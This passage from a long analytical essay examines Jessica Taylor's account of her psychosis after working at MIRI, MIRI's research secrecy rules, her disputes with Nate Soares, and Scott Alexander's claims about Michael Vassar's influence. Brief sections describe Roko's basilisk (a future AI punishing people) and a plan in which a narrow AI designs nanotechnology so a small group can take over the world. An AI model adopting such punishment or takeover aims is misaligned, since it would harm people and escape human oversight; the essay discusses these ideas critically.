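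Taylor considers silence the main problem. She thinks she could have coped better with disturbing ideas if she had been free to talk about them, and she feels calmer the more openly she discusses what happened. In October she also suggested that Leverage had handled strange experiences better, because its members could discuss them as a group and, as far as she knew, none had been admitted to a psychiatric hospital. The lack of admissions is poor evidence, since people who needed treatment may not have got it. Alexander answered that Leverage had brought on something like mass hysteria by taking demons seriously. Taylor replied that she had never wanted anyone at MIRI to agree that demons were real, only to discuss and test such ideas rationally.

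### Cause or content

A MIRI employee who had not worked there at the same time as Taylor stated the main objection to her account. He could not see how MIRI's policies had contributed to her psychosis, except that they were in place when she fell ill and so "became a part of the psychosis". He granted that a professionally paranoid workplace does not help someone who is already becoming psychotic.

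The delusions drew on much besides her job. Taylor had been reading M. Scott Peck, a psychotherapist who wrote about evil and about patients with something resembling demonic possession. A chapter describing hell in Scott Alexander's novel *Unsong* disturbed her. After her ecstatic moment in the sunlight, she described it with a term from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, whom she had also been reading. Nobody thinks that Heidegger made her ill, and a delusion's resemblance to a research topic is no better evidence of its cause than a resemblance to a novel.

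But her ideas could have helped cause the illness by keeping her awake. The second friend thought she was so anxious partly because of what she was anxious about. Taylor also says that fear of the people around her stopped her from sleeping normally, and lost sleep can help trigger psychosis. This could be true even if her delusions did not resemble her work. However, she had just taken a psychedelic, which could have caused both the sleeplessness and the fear.

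The timing also favors the drug and the lost sleep as triggers, since they came days before the hallucinations, while she had left MIRI months before. After leaving, however, she still had the same friends and was involved in the same quarrels. By her own description, she was a "dissident" that year, trying to gather people into a splinter group. She took the psychedelic because she was already unhappy with the state of her mind. If her time at MIRI was part of the reason for that unhappiness, the job contributed to the breakdown by helping lead her to take the drug.

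Her former colleague attributed her breakdown to a combination of the burden of responsibility, a poisonous political atmosphere, psychedelics, and a latent tendency toward psychosis, and doubted that any one of the four would have been enough. He said every episode he remembered her having in 2017 and 2018 came directly from a psychedelic trip that went on too long. He thought the content of MIRI's research had nothing to do with her breakdown.

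Taylor replied that his four factors were the vast majority of the explanation and that she partly agreed about the red herring. This is a large concession, since her post has a section headed "Thinking about extreme AI torture scenarios was part of my job". She said she had first meant to write that modeling such scenarios at work may have contributed, "but I'm not sure". She adopted a stronger version after an early reader told her she was badly understating the connection.

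Taylor was more doubtful about the latent tendency. She has a family history of bipolar disorder, though not of psychosis, which puts her among the people for whom psychedelics are riskier. Another commenter objected that a "tendency" explains nothing unless someone says what it consists of. He or she proposed that Taylor had taken the dangers of AI more seriously and less ironically than the people around her, while under pressure to keep quiet. An uninvolved reader recognized the same trait in himself and expected that he would have suffered similarly.

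Someone else asked what share of intellectually curious graduate students would suffer as she had in that environment. Taylor guessed 30%, though she said it was hard to estimate, and nobody has data that could test the figure. She thought that even those without obvious problems might become less productive or mildly depressed. Before she took the job, she considered herself fairly resilient and would not have expected to suffer this way.

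### Her own qualifications

In October, Taylor wrote that she was not sad to have gone to MIRI instead of Google or academia, and had no reason to think either would have been better for her mind or her career. In December she added that MIRI had paid her substantially more than a university would have, and had let her work on fascinating questions with very smart people. She also says that she learned a lot from the illness very quickly, though it caused her great emotional pain.

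She rejected "cult" as the main charge against either MIRI or Leverage. She argued that the label makes a group's problems look far worse than those of normal companies, which in her view often do serious psychological damage too. She based this on *Moral Mazes*, the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers, and on conversations with people who had worked in management. She has not been consistent about this. In December she described discouraging contact with critics as a common cult tactic, and called MIRI a "scientistic math cult" before crossing out the words and substituting a politer phrase.

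One commenter argued that if MIRI was no worse than other employers, Taylor's breakdown must have had more to do with her than with MIRI. Taylor answered that something can cause a breakdown even if it is common. If bosses everywhere gave people ridiculous assignments and some of those people became ill, each of them could truthfully say which assignment was responsible. Her logic is sound, but if MIRI was no worse than other employers, her story is not a reason to single it out.

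She also asked readers not to single out individuals either. She wrote that many people had contributed, including herself, and that she was trying to trace causes without assigning blame. Her list of influences on the psychosis has more than 20 names, including Yudkowsky, Soares, several of the friends who cared for her, Carl Jung, the Buddha and Jesus Christ. She says she mentions Soares so often because he was her boss, and that she does not think he acted especially badly for someone in authority.

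In the same post, though, she guesses that Soares and Yudkowsky each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar did, while calling the guess highly uncertain. In the discussion under the post, she wrote that Vassar was her friend and that she had a "political motive" to keep people from singling him out. She thought this had probably made her write more like a lawyer than she otherwise would have. Others also helped with the text, and a co-writer largely wrote the opening summary, which says that MIRI "coerced" her into seeing herself as extremely powerful and likely to cause immense damage. Taylor said she could not have written that paragraph herself, but kept it because on reflection it seemed true.

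## What MIRI asked its researchers to keep secret

Taylor thought silence did her more harm than the disturbing ideas, and some of that silence was MIRI policy. She and Soares remember the policy differently, and they disagree about several conversations in which she thought he was hinting at dangerous knowledge.

### The rules Taylor remembers

According to *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, many researchers moved to secret projects after the leaders' timelines shortened, and Taylor learned almost nothing about them. She says researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague might have to reveal that their project was secret. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, whom she later identified as Soares, and he would connect people with similar projects.

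A friend told Taylor that keeping people from talking to each other was a standard tactic of abusive cults. A critic commenting on *Occupational Infohazards* replied that cults do this to stop members from comparing accounts of mistreatment, whereas MIRI's rule covered only research. Taylor answered that MIRI studied decision theory, so discussing research was one way to discuss whether the secrecy made sense. Her answer is unconvincing, since by her own account she could complain about the rule directly.

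Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive. People discouraged her, saying that a real conversation about this among rationalists would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous. She later published similar forecasts and invites readers to judge how dangerous they are. The objection is hard to reconcile with MIRI's publication of its researchers' combined estimate in April 2017. Taylor also expected AGI later than her colleagues did, and a forecast of slow progress seems unlikely to make anyone hurry.

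Her third example is mathematics about extortion. Suppose an extortionist demands $5 and threatens to do $10 of damage, which would cost him $1. A victim who thinks only about this one threat will pay, because losing $5 is better than losing $10. But if the extortionist knows the victim will never pay, he can only lose $1 by going ahead, so he does better to leave the victim alone. The extortionist can also commit to carrying out his threat, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel so that the other driver has to swerve. If both commit, the damage happens and both lose.

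Taylor says MIRI's leaders were studying models of this kind and kept the details private, mostly without saying what harm they feared. She links this to Yudkowsky's strong reaction to "Roko's basilisk", a LessWrong user's argument that a future AI might punish people who had not helped to create it. One possible worry is that a better theory of threats would help people make them as well as resist them. But Thomas Schelling and other economists had published the basic theory decades earlier, so the case for secrecy would have to depend on something new in MIRI's version.

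Soares remembers the privacy rules coming from the researchers. Several wanted to do closed research, which led to long discussions about whether a project's leader could keep its results, direction and even list of participants private. To get everyone back to work, he told them something like "come to me if you're having trouble". He recalls telling Taylor afterwards that she could work on whatever she liked, as privately as she liked, and that anyone with a closed project who wanted her help would let her know. He says that only the defaults had changed, and that she could still publicize her own research with his full support.

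Taylor replied that she remembered hearing about the policy at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She said she had thought it bad enough to complain about, and that it might then have been changed. She added that Yudkowsky had not disputed it in a recent conversation.

In both accounts, people did not have to reveal whether they were working on something secret, and Soares was the person to ask. The accounts differ on whether a researcher was allowed to ask a colleague. Soares could fire anyone on the small staff, so they could easily have heard his offer of help in a meeting as an order.

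Taylor says the secrecy also made researchers suspicious of their own and each other's motives. People normally share information with those whose intentions they trust, so she thought withholding it from the staff made more sense if the staff might have bad motives. She then spent a lot of time asking herself whether her own motives were bad. The critic objected that she was ignoring explanations that had nothing to do with motives. An obvious one is that well-meaning people also reveal secrets by accident.

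The best example Taylor could think of MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health was that they referred her to Salamon to learn the psychological side of keeping secrets. She did not take up the referral, because she doubted that Salamon would put helping her above political loyalties. She thought the suggestion amounted to learning "to shut up better".

### What MIRI said publicly

MIRI announced a general policy in November 2018, 17 months after Taylor left. Its research would be "nondisclosed by default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares, who wrote the announcement, argued that research meant to make AI safer could also help people build AGI sooner. He also thought researchers were shying away from new ideas because they felt obliged to work out first whether each one might be dangerous. If everything was private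 at first, he thought, they could think freely and decide about publication later.

So MIRI intended the policy partly to relieve a worry much like Taylor's, that having the wrong thought could do harm. The early version seems to have made that worry worse for her. Being able to keep an idea private helps someone who fears publishing it by mistake, but someone who already fears her own thoughts may take the privacy as confirmation that they are dangerous.

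In 2020 MIRI reported "limited progress" in the research directions it had started in 2017, which had excited its leaders most. It said its leaders were now looking for more promising approaches. Donors had therefore funded the work for about three years, mostly without being able to read it, before they learned that it was going slowly.

Taylor had another reason to distrust MIRI's public statements. While working there, she objected to a MIRI blog post about OpenAI that she thought gave a misleadingly favorable impression. By her account, Soares insisted that calling the news exciting was not a lie, since the word could describe any strong feeling, good or bad. In 2021 he wrote that he had felt some real hope about OpenAI but had also been very worried, and had thought it politic to praise a new organization in public and try to redirect it in private. He had expected readers to recognize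 the post as official politeness. He now considered this a mistake, credited Taylor with spotting it early, and said he no longer thought he should speak as the organization instead of as himself.

### Did Soares ask her to design an AGI?

Soares first replied to Taylor in October 2021. He was wary of making people think they couldn't criticize a former employer without the employer arguing back. He believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but he recognized the conversations behind a few of her claims and felt misunderstood. He said they had regularly miscommunicated in the period before she left, and that a comment by another user, orthonormal, roughly matched his recollections. In December he was more frustrated, and wrote that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted".

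The most disputed conversation was about how to build AGI. Taylor wrote that Soares told her the pieces probably already existed and someone just had to put them together. He would not say how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out and said she was capable of it. Taylor, who had a master's degree and had studied machine learning, thought this was a "completely ridiculous expectation". She compared it to a machine learning course whose final project is to build a working AGI without any hints.

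She concluded that he was asking her to pretend. She thought that joining an inner circle at MIRI required claiming to know something too dangerous to discuss. She pointed out that secret knowledge can still be tested, as it was in the 15th and 16th centuries, when mathematicians used secret methods to win public contests. She wrote that Soares and the others had not used their supposed knowledge to win bets or make persuasive arguments, but had let the impression that they knew more discredit people who disagreed with them.

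Soares remembers arguing with Taylor about when AGI would arrive. She was saying that it would not be in their lifetimes, and he was trying to persuade her that nobody could be confident of this without knowing a good deal about what was still missing. When he failed to persuade her, he said in exasperation that, for all they knew, the missing insights were already in the published literature. He wrote that he did not think this especially likely and had never meant to imply that he had found the insights himself.

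Soares thought the assignment might have been an exercise he had been recommending for a couple of years. Every six months or so, a researcher opens a text file and tries to write pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for a safe AI, ignoring limits on computing power. The attempt is meant to fail, and where it fails shows the researcher what they do not yet understand. He recalled Taylor suggesting this exercise, or more general versions of it, to potential hires. He guessed that he had referred to it in shorthand soon after MIRI adopted its new privacy rules, and that she had misunderstood him. He told her he had never believed she could create a workable AGI design, and apologized for the miscommunication.

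Taylor added Soares's corrections to her post and agreed that his remark sounded more reasonable as he described it, but she still defended her interpretation. She argued that because Soares had also been saying that AI might come within 20 years, it was natural to think he meant the remark about the missing insights seriously. She also said that if he wanted her to see for herself that the pieces existed, only a working AGI design could show it, since the many designs that don't work are no evidence of that.

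Taylor's argument depends on Soares having given her the exercise to prove his remark, in which case he was asking for the impossible. If he recommended it separately, he wanted a design that failed. Taylor did not dispute his account of the exercise in her reply. Before Soares replied, the critic had noted that it makes little sense to refuse to tell someone a dangerous secret and then urge her to discover it, and had taken this as a sign of a serious misunderstanding on at least one side. Soares's account removes this oddity, because in it the exercise was not meant to uncover the secret.

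The critic also noticed that Taylor's opening summary claimed more than her story did. The summary originally said she had been told that MIRI already knew of a working design and that she could come up with one on short notice. The story says only that the pieces were probably available and that she was able to work it out. She later changed the summary to say that the exchange had implied these things. After reading several such corrections, another commenter concluded that any paraphrase by Taylor would probably misrepresent the speaker, partly because she was choosing the remarks she had found most surprising or objectionable. That may be too harsh on her paraphrases in general, but it is a good reason to prefer Soares's account of this exchange.

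Secrecy probably prolonged the misunderstanding. In an ordinary workplace, someone who hears that the pieces of an invention are already available can ask which pieces. Taylor says she could have asked more questions, but doing so felt risky when relations were so tense. She also believed Soares would refuse to answer some questions.

### The plan to save the world

In October Taylor had compared MIRI with Leverage, which she described as having a plan to save the world that included taking over the world. She wrote that MIRI also had a "world-saving plan", though not a secret one, since Yudkowsky had discussed it on Arbital. Soares often said that people needed a plan and should make one by working backwards from a world free of AI risk.

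In her example, researchers build a "genie", an AI that carries out a narrow task without taking charge of the whole future. The genie designs nanotechnology, meaning machines on the scale of molecules. People use the nanotechnology to make a working copy of a human mind on a computer, and a small group that includes this copy can then take over the world.

Soares objected to the words "we must". He would have called the plan his "current best concrete idea" and did not have much confidence in it. He had written at the time that the point of a concrete plan isn't to believe it will work. A detailed plan can still be useful because it gives people something specific to criticize. He also thought she had misunderstood "we", by which he meant humanity, not MIRI. He regularly urged every team working on AGI to think about how its technology could end the period of greatest danger. He recalled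 trying to explain this to her at the time and thought perhaps it "didn't stick".

Taylor replied that she had offered the plan only as an example and had not said which small group would take over. She accepted that the comparison with Leverage might have suggested she meant MIRI, and added a clarification to her post. They mostly agreed on both points in the end. In his reply, Soares did not address her phrase about taking over the world, which many readers would find the most alarming part. Taylor thought taking over might be necessary if others were already trying to seize control and none of them would govern acceptably, but she saw obvious problems with several groups each trying to control everything.

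The meaning of "we" also came up in a disagreement about DeepMind. Taylor had suggested persuading its researchers to care about alignment. She remembers Soares and Yudkowsky calling this naive and saying it was reasonable for MIRI to develop precursors to AGI itself, in competition with such companies. Soares denied thinking of it as us against them. He said he had talked with the leaders of AI laboratories and still favored doing so, but expected changing enough minds to take too long. He thought the laboratories would be easier to persuade once someone had solved alignment. Taylor answered that MIRI's alignment research at the time included some work on making AI more capable, so trying to finish before DeepMind built AGI was still competing.

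### Could anyone check whether the secrecy was necessary?

Taylor's most general criticism is that MIRI's staff and donors could not check whether its secrecy was justified. MIRI asked a lot of them because of extraordinary claims about its importance. She says it withheld the information they needed to assess those claims, on the grounds that the information was dangerous, and also withheld what they needed to judge whether it was. She called this a "black hole at the center of the organization" and said that MIRI was in effect asking everyone to submit to its leaders' personal authority.

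The general argument for secrecy was public, however, and anyone could dispute it without seeing particular results. They could ask whether alignment research was likely to speed up AGI, or whether a few people in Berkeley were likely to discover anything that large companies would not. Taylor's criticism is much stronger when applied to individual results. If MIRI said a theorem was too dangerous to publish, an outsider could not check that claim without seeing the theorem. MIRI could have addressed this by showing closed work to a few trusted outsiders, much as Open Philanthropy had commissioned a review of MIRI's best papers in 2016.

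Donors faced the same difficulty. One potential supporter had discussed MIRI's research with its staff in moderate depth and could not always follow why they had chosen a direction. The supporter counted this slightly against the research, since natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain, but had also seen people at MIRI repeatedly fail to explain something and then succeed. Talking with MIRI's researchers was therefore a partial way to evaluate their work, but only for people they had time to meet.

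Taylor took the "limited progress" that MIRI reported in 2020 as evidence that Soares had never known how to build AGI. The critic agreed with her conclusion but not her reasoning. MIRI's report was about its research directions, and a group can make slow progress on alignment even if it knows how to build AGI. The report does show that MIRI's claims for its secret research could be partly checked, but only after several years.

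The rule against asking colleagues about their projects is easier to assess because that requires no secret knowledge. Taylor pointed out that the rule hid only who was working on something secret, which would reveal little about AI. Researchers could have said that they were on a secret project without saying which one. This seems right. She also inferred that the rule's real purpose might be to dominate people by isolating them, perhaps without anyone intending it. Soares's account offers a more ordinary explanation. He describes researchers circling privacy questions "like moths to a flame", and people in that mood may well adopt more caution than they need.

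One commenter thought readers were overreacting, because such secrecy is normal in government and military work. People with security clearances are not allowed to discuss some projects even with members of their own small group, or to admit that certain projects exist. When they are unsure, they ask someone more senior. The commenter did not know how MIRI applied its rules, but thought they sounded reasonable if applied properly.

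Taylor was unimpressed by this precedent. She argued that many mainstream institutions work against their own stated missions, and gave the handling of COVID-19 as an example. Another commenter found this a weak argument against secrecy, and it is, because an institution can fail at public health and still have sensible rules about classified information. Taylor gave a better example in December, when she cited Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at the RAND Corporation and leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971. The papers showed that officials had concealed how far the Vietnam War had expanded. Clearances and formal rules do not stop people from using secrecy to hide misconduct.

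Even so, cleared workplaces have protections that MIRI lacked. Their rules are written and detailed, so two employees are less likely to leave the same meeting with different ideas of what they may ask. In the United States, inspectors general and congressional committees can examine secret programs, and employees who suspect wrongdoing have a legal, if imperfect, way to report it without going through their boss. Most classified documents are also eventually considered for release. Taylor's main recourse was Soares, who ran the organization, supervised her and answered questions about the rules. She could not easily turn to her friends, because so many belonged to the same community.

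With only a handful of researchers, MIRI could not have copied a government's security system, but it could have written its rules down and named someone outside the management to hear complaints. In the discussion of Taylor's first post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy said she wanted MIRI to be more open about its management and high-level plans, though not necessarily about its technical work. She feared that a scandal at MIRI could damage the whole field, and argued that nearly everything comes out eventually. Most of what distressed Taylor concerned management and high-level plans. She could have done without knowing her colleagues' technical results if she had known what the secrecy rules were, who had made them and why.

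### Later accounts of working with MIRI

*I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, published in June 2022, describes one person's application for a software engineering job at MIRI. The applicant applied in February 2020 and took a multiple-choice test. MIRI then stopped hiring because of the pandemic and promised to get in touch when hiring resumed, but never did.

The forum question *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, apparently by the same person, gives more detail. The applicant had worked through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to impress the recruiter. After hearing that the recruiter had left, the applicant applied again and got an automated reply in the recruiter's name, with a link to the same test. This happened years after Taylor left and doesn't concern secrecy, but it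 suggests that MIRI was careless about telling people where they stood, which could also have left its researchers unsure what they were allowed to ask.

A 2023 discussion of how Soares communicates is more relevant to his disputes with Taylor. In 2022, Soares had apologized to another alignment researcher after a conversation. He wrote in an email that an "obvious takeaway" was to give his list of warnings about working with him to anyone who asked to discuss alignment ideas. He later failed to warn several people a colleague had hired, and the researcher thought he had broken his word. Soares agreed that he should have warned them, but said he had meant it as a sensible thing to try, not as a solemn responsibility.

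Once again, Soares meant a remark loosely and the researcher took it as firm. This supports his view that he and Taylor misunderstood each other, but it also makes it less likely that the problem was entirely hers. This time the remark was in writing, and the researcher's interpretation was reasonable.

Soares had meanwhile turned his list into a communication handbook. It suggested other ways to hold a conversation that was going badly, but he found that nobody asked to use them. Switching seemed to help when he noticed the frustration and suggested it himself. People who work for someone may be reluctant to interrupt him even with his written permission. This may be why his assurances to Taylor that she was free to disagree had so little effect. The other researcher accepted that Soares had made some effort but still had "very serious concerns".

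By then MIRI was becoming more open. In 2022 its staff said they were less sure which technical approach was best and had come to think that more candid conversation would improve humanity's chances. That year they released *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a document by Yudkowsky from November 2017, five months after Taylor left. It sets out what a responsible AGI project would need, including the ability to keep its research closed. Staff had wanted to publish it for years but never managed a revision they liked, so they released it almost unedited.

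In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An organization that tries to persuade the public has much less use for secrecy, so the 2018 policy covers far less of MIRI's work in 2026 than it once did. Most of the closed research from 2017 to 2020 remains unpublished, and outsiders still cannot tell whether any of it was dangerous enough to hide.

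## The dispute over Michael Vassar's influence

Scott Alexander thought Taylor was blaming the wrong people. In an October 2021 comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, he wrote that the breakdowns of 2017 to 2019 had clustered around Michael Vassar, the former head of MIRI who had become its critic. Alexander thought MIRI and CFAR were connected to the breakdowns mainly because Vassar had found his followers in their social network.

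### Alexander's comment

Alexander described an informal group he called "the Vassarites". He said they believed that ordinary society was hopelessly corrupt and conformist, and that people needed to "jailbreak" themselves from it through painful conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelic drugs. He made four main claims about them.

- Vassar made people connected with MIRI and CFAR paranoid about both organizations.
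- He convinced them to take lots of drugs.
- His circle mostly regarded the borderline psychosis that followed as a success, and discouraged people who became fully psychotic from seeking treatment.
- Most and perhaps all of the people who broke down were involved with his circle or with the group around a blogger called Ziz, which Alexander considered an offshoot of it.

Alexander inferred some of this from Taylor's post. She had written that psychosis does not have to be bad and cited R. D. Laing, a psychiatrist famous in the 1960s for treating madness as a possible route to insight. Alexander also quoted Ziz's blog on her conversations with Vassar. He noted that Ziz and Taylor had each tried to start a group opposed to CFAR, and did not think this was a coincidence. He admitted that he lacked "hard evidence of all these points" and that, as a psychiatrist, he was obviously biased.

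Some of the stories were wrong. According to one, Vassar had got Zack Davis, a friend of his and Taylor's, out of a psychiatric ward. Davis said he had started this story himself while ill. He said Vassar had only visited him, which helped a great deal, and the hospital had discharged him normally. Devi Borg, whom Ziz had also written about, returned to an old account to correct a false rumor about herself.

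Alexander wrote that Vassar had always been kind to him and did not cause psychosis on purpose, and that many smart people worked with Vassar without becoming psychotic. He saw no need to ostracize Vassar, except perhaps from settings full of vulnerable people. He mainly advised people to refuse if someone from the group offered them drugs along with a talk about the corruption of the world.

Alexander then spoke with Vassar and added an update. They agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalist community. That part included many trans women, many mathematically minded people and some people Vassar had influenced, though Vassar might not have been a central member of it. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people spread. Vassar denied this and promised to explain more when Alexander had time.

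Alexander had originally written that Vassar influenced people directly and persuaded them to take drugs, but in the update he conceded that Vassar might only have started some ideas that reached them through others. He left the original text in place above the update, and a commenter warned him that people who had already read it would probably not see the addition.

### What the people who had been ill said

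Taylor, Davis, Borg and Eric Bruylant have all written publicly about their psychosis and Vassar's part in it. None of them considers him the main cause. They are not neutral witnesses, since Taylor and Davis were his friends, and people can be wrong about what made them ill. But they knew much more than Alexander did about what they had taken, whom they had talked to and when.

Vassar encouraged distrust of MIRI and CFAR. Davis confirmed that they had often discussed how the organizations and the wider community had failed to live up to their stated purposes, and asked what else Vassar should have done if he sincerely believed this. Taylor wrote in *Occupational Infohazards* that she had sensed people around her acting harmfully before she discussed it with Vassar, and that the discussion was a relief.

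Taylor also found Vassar's outlook less dark than that of MIRI's leaders. As she understood them, they expected other laboratories to destroy the world. Vassar thought people in large institutions were too busy fighting one another to coordinate on anything so harmful. A critic pointed out that an AI disaster would not need coordination, because it could happen without anyone intending it. That is a good argument against Vassar's view, but Taylor could still have found his view easier to live with.

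Anna Salamon of CFAR had worried about Vassar's influence well before Alexander's comment. By Taylor's account, Salamon said Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". She thought this was bad because a community that did not agree on its leaders would struggle to get things done. Taylor and some friends found the remark cultish. Salamon said years later that she had been worried about bias, because Vassar was giving people reasons to think less of Yudkowsky but none to think more of him. Taylor remembers the concern as mainly about common leadership. In either version, Salamon was worried about people's loyalty or judgment, so the remark is not early evidence that Vassar was making anyone ill.

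One former member of the circle gave more support to Alexander's first claim. They wrote that Vassar had "induced mental damage" in them, partly through the way he speaks, and that they had grown more irritable and misanthropic while working on a project with him. They also credited him with teaching them true things, and said they had since recovered and were happier than before.

The evidence about drugs is mixed. Davis recalled Vassar recommending cannabis and psilocybin. Davis always refused because of his own psychiatric history, and he strongly disagrees with Vassar about the risks. Taylor had tried psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, partly at the suggestion of other friends. Borg named "very casual drug use that even Michael chided me for" as the main contributor to her psychosis. A commenter passed on a rumor that drugs Vassar had recommended were behind Bruylant's episode.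 Two people who had looked into the case at the time had found no sign of drugs, and the commenter dropped the idea after hearing from a friend of Bruylant's.

Vassar recommended drugs, at least once to someone for whom they were a bad idea, but none of the four said that a psychedelic he had recommended set off their illness. Taylor defended his opinion of psychedelics by citing clinical research at Johns Hopkins and elsewhere, but this is a weak defense because such trials usually exclude people with a personal or family history of psychosis. The clearest harm from his advice came from the more ordinary medication he suggested for Taylor's sleep, which by her account intensified her psychosis. She called the suggestion a reasonable guess, but thought he might have foreseen the effect if he had considered it more carefully.

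The testimony contradicts Alexander's claim about treatment more directly than his other claims. Taylor's friends were in touch with Vassar when they decided to send her to a psychiatric institution. She believes he was in the group chat where they made the decision, though she is not sure. On 9 October 2017, Vassar messaged Davis to ask him to come by, because he wanted to know how similar Davis's situation had been to Taylor's. The message ended, "We really don't want this happening so frequently."

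This message is better evidence than anyone's memory, since Vassar wrote it privately, four years before anyone accused him in the thread. It shows that he did not regard Taylor's breakdown as a success. The words "so frequently" suggest that he had already noticed several cases among people he knew.

However, the message does not cover milder states. Taylor granted that Vassar considers mental states slightly in the direction of psychosis useful for some intellectual work. She pointed out that Alexander himself had cited research that found greater verbal ability in relatives of people with schizophrenia. A critic replied that citing such research is very different from thinking it wise to push anyone toward that state.

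Alexander also had some firsthand evidence. When Davis was having a harder time in 2019, Alexander emailed Vassar's friends, accused them of making things worse and asked them to leave Davis alone until he felt better. By his account, they answered that it was correct to be distressed on learning that one's whole society is corrupt. Another commenter remembered people in the circle bringing up the evils of involuntary commitment for no apparent reason, and thought this had turned people against psychiatrists, and anyone who might call one, before they needed help. Someone could absorb that attitude even if Vassar never advised anyone in particular to avoid a hospital.

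Alexander's last claim was that nearly all of the cases belonged to the same circle. Davis, who had his break in February 2017, said Vassar played no part in causing it, though the two talked and corresponded often from that year until 2020. Taylor knew of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic between 2017 and 2021 without talking much with either Vassar or Ziz. These cases rule out "all" and, because the total was so small, make "most" doubtful.

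Bruylant's account comes closest to Alexander's. Vassar was central to Bruylant's delusions, and by the time Bruylant was arrested, he had filled a notebook with the words "Vassar is God" and "Vassar is the Devil". On the worst night, in a hotel, he tried to steady himself by giving his mental image of Vassar more control over his thoughts, and became much worse. But he had met Vassar only a few times, and he named several other causes, including extreme physical and mental stress and the belief that an apocalypse would kill everyone he cared about.

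Bruylant did not blame Vassar directly, because he thought Vassar could not have foreseen what happened. But he thought Vassar's committed efforts to disrupt people's picture of reality could harm some of them, and he hoped Vassar had become more careful. Taylor argued that Vassar could hardly have caused a breakdown in someone he barely knew, and that the people between them mattered much more. She suspected that Bruylant's idea of Vassar as the devil might be connected with Salamon, who had once called Vassar that in exaggeration. Taylor had thought "Michael Vassar is God" during a psychedelic trip earlier in 2017, and had told a couple of people. When someone asked whether the idea could have reached Bruylant this way, she said it was possible but unlikely.

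### Did Vassar cause breakdowns or attract people at risk?

Davis offered another explanation for why so many people who knew Vassar had become ill. Vassar had once told him he sought out people high in "psychoticism", a personality trait defined by the psychologist Hans Eysenck. People who score high on it tend to be unconventional and impulsive, and Eysenck believed the trait reflected a vulnerability to psychosis.

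Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 in a community will have a psychotic break within a few years, but that the rate is one in 10 among the people Vassar likes best. If he befriends 40 of them, about four will have a break even if his conversation has no effect. An observer who expected the community's usual rate would predict fewer than one case and would naturally suspect Vassar.

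Another commenter suggested a second selection effect. Most people avoid someone who is having a breakdown, because helping is hard and they will be blamed if it goes badly, so anyone who helps repeatedly will be present at several disasters. This commenter said they had seen Vassar step in on a fair number of occasions that ended well and that nobody else heard about.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither excludes some causal effect. Alexander thought the "very high rate" at which conversations with Vassar ended in breakdowns still had to mean something. Nobody knows the rate, because nobody has counted the people who talked with Vassar at length and stayed well. A fair test would compare everyone who talked with him at length to equally vulnerable people who never met him. Alexander may have had better evidence than he published, since he mentioned private emails with Davis that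 he would not quote without permission.

One reader thought Vassar's taste for such people was damning in itself, because it suggested that he chose people on the edge of psychosis and pushed them over it. Davis replied that everyone with unusual ideas looks for a receptive audience. He noted that Yudkowsky's admirers had spent $28,000 giving copies of his Harry Potter novel to winners of mathematics contests, and that a hostile observer could say they were filling innocent young heads with stories about a robot apocalypse. The reader accepted that Davis had a point.

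Someone else said the two audiences differed. People who are good at mathematics may be better at judging an argument about AI, whether or not the argument is right, while people prone to psychosis may merely be more likely to accept an argument that the world is not what it seems. On this view, the cases would be comparable only if Yudkowsky's admirers had sought out people who already felt they had no future.

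Davis's explanation makes it less likely that Vassar caused the breakdowns, but it also makes Vassar's advice about drugs harder to excuse. If Vassar knew he was drawn to people with a higher risk of psychosis, he had more reason than most people not to recommend psychedelics to his friends.

### If talk can cause psychosis

Taylor argued that Alexander and his supporters were being inconsistent. She said people in the thread were congratulating themselves on being saner than Leverage Research, whose members feared harmful "mental objects", but some of the same people now thought that Vassar could drive others mad by talking to them.

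She thought that when Alexander discussed Leverage, he assumed people cannot have such strong effects on each other's minds, but when he discussed Vassar, he assumed they can. If they cannot, she argued, then Leverage's fears were silly, but so is the charge against Vassar. If they can, then the charge is plausible, but so were some of Leverage's fears, and the subject deserves careful study instead of ridicule.

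Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward". He would have preferred to assume that adults can judge arguments for themselves and leave groups that harm them. But he thought that assumption alone could not explain cults or emotionally abusive relationships. He admitted to being somewhat inconsistent, and said he would rather stay that way than adopt a tidy theory too soon and miss something.

Another commenter suggested that people may differ enormously in how much harm they can do by talking, so it could be silly to worry about 99.99% of them and sensible to worry about the rest. If Vassar is one of those few, Alexander can without inconsistency fear him and think that Leverage's members were wrong to fear their colleagues. Taylor replied that there must then be a reason a few people are so powerful, and that it would be worth finding out. She also thought some of the few might have been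 at Leverage, where members had learned from unusually skilled bodyworkers.

Her answer is reasonable, but her two possibilities leave out the ordinary ways talk can hurt people. If someone with no unusual mental power persuades a friend to distrust doctors, colleagues and family, and also recommends psychedelics, the friend may well end up ill with nobody to turn to. In the simplest version of his theory, Alexander suggested something similar, that Vassar was good at spotting people on the verge of psychosis and then advised them to take drugs. This explanation fits neither of Taylor's possibilities, but the testimony about drugs gives it little support.

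A reader who had met Vassar suggested a more convincing explanation. Many people in the community based their sense of being good on their work in effective altruism or AI alignment. The reader had once stopped enjoying an argument with a committed effective altruist after realizing that it called the man's entire life into question. Vassar argued very persuasively that much of this work was a sham. Someone who believed him but still judged themselves by their work might conclude that they were evil, as several people had while ill.

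Bruylant's experience fits this explanation. He recalled that when he defended effective altruism, Vassar told him that his "pattern must be erased from the world". The explanation also treats Vassar and MIRI as parts of the same process, in which the community taught people that their moral worth depended on a few enormous problems and Vassar told them that they were not helping to solve any.

### "Demons" and "auras"

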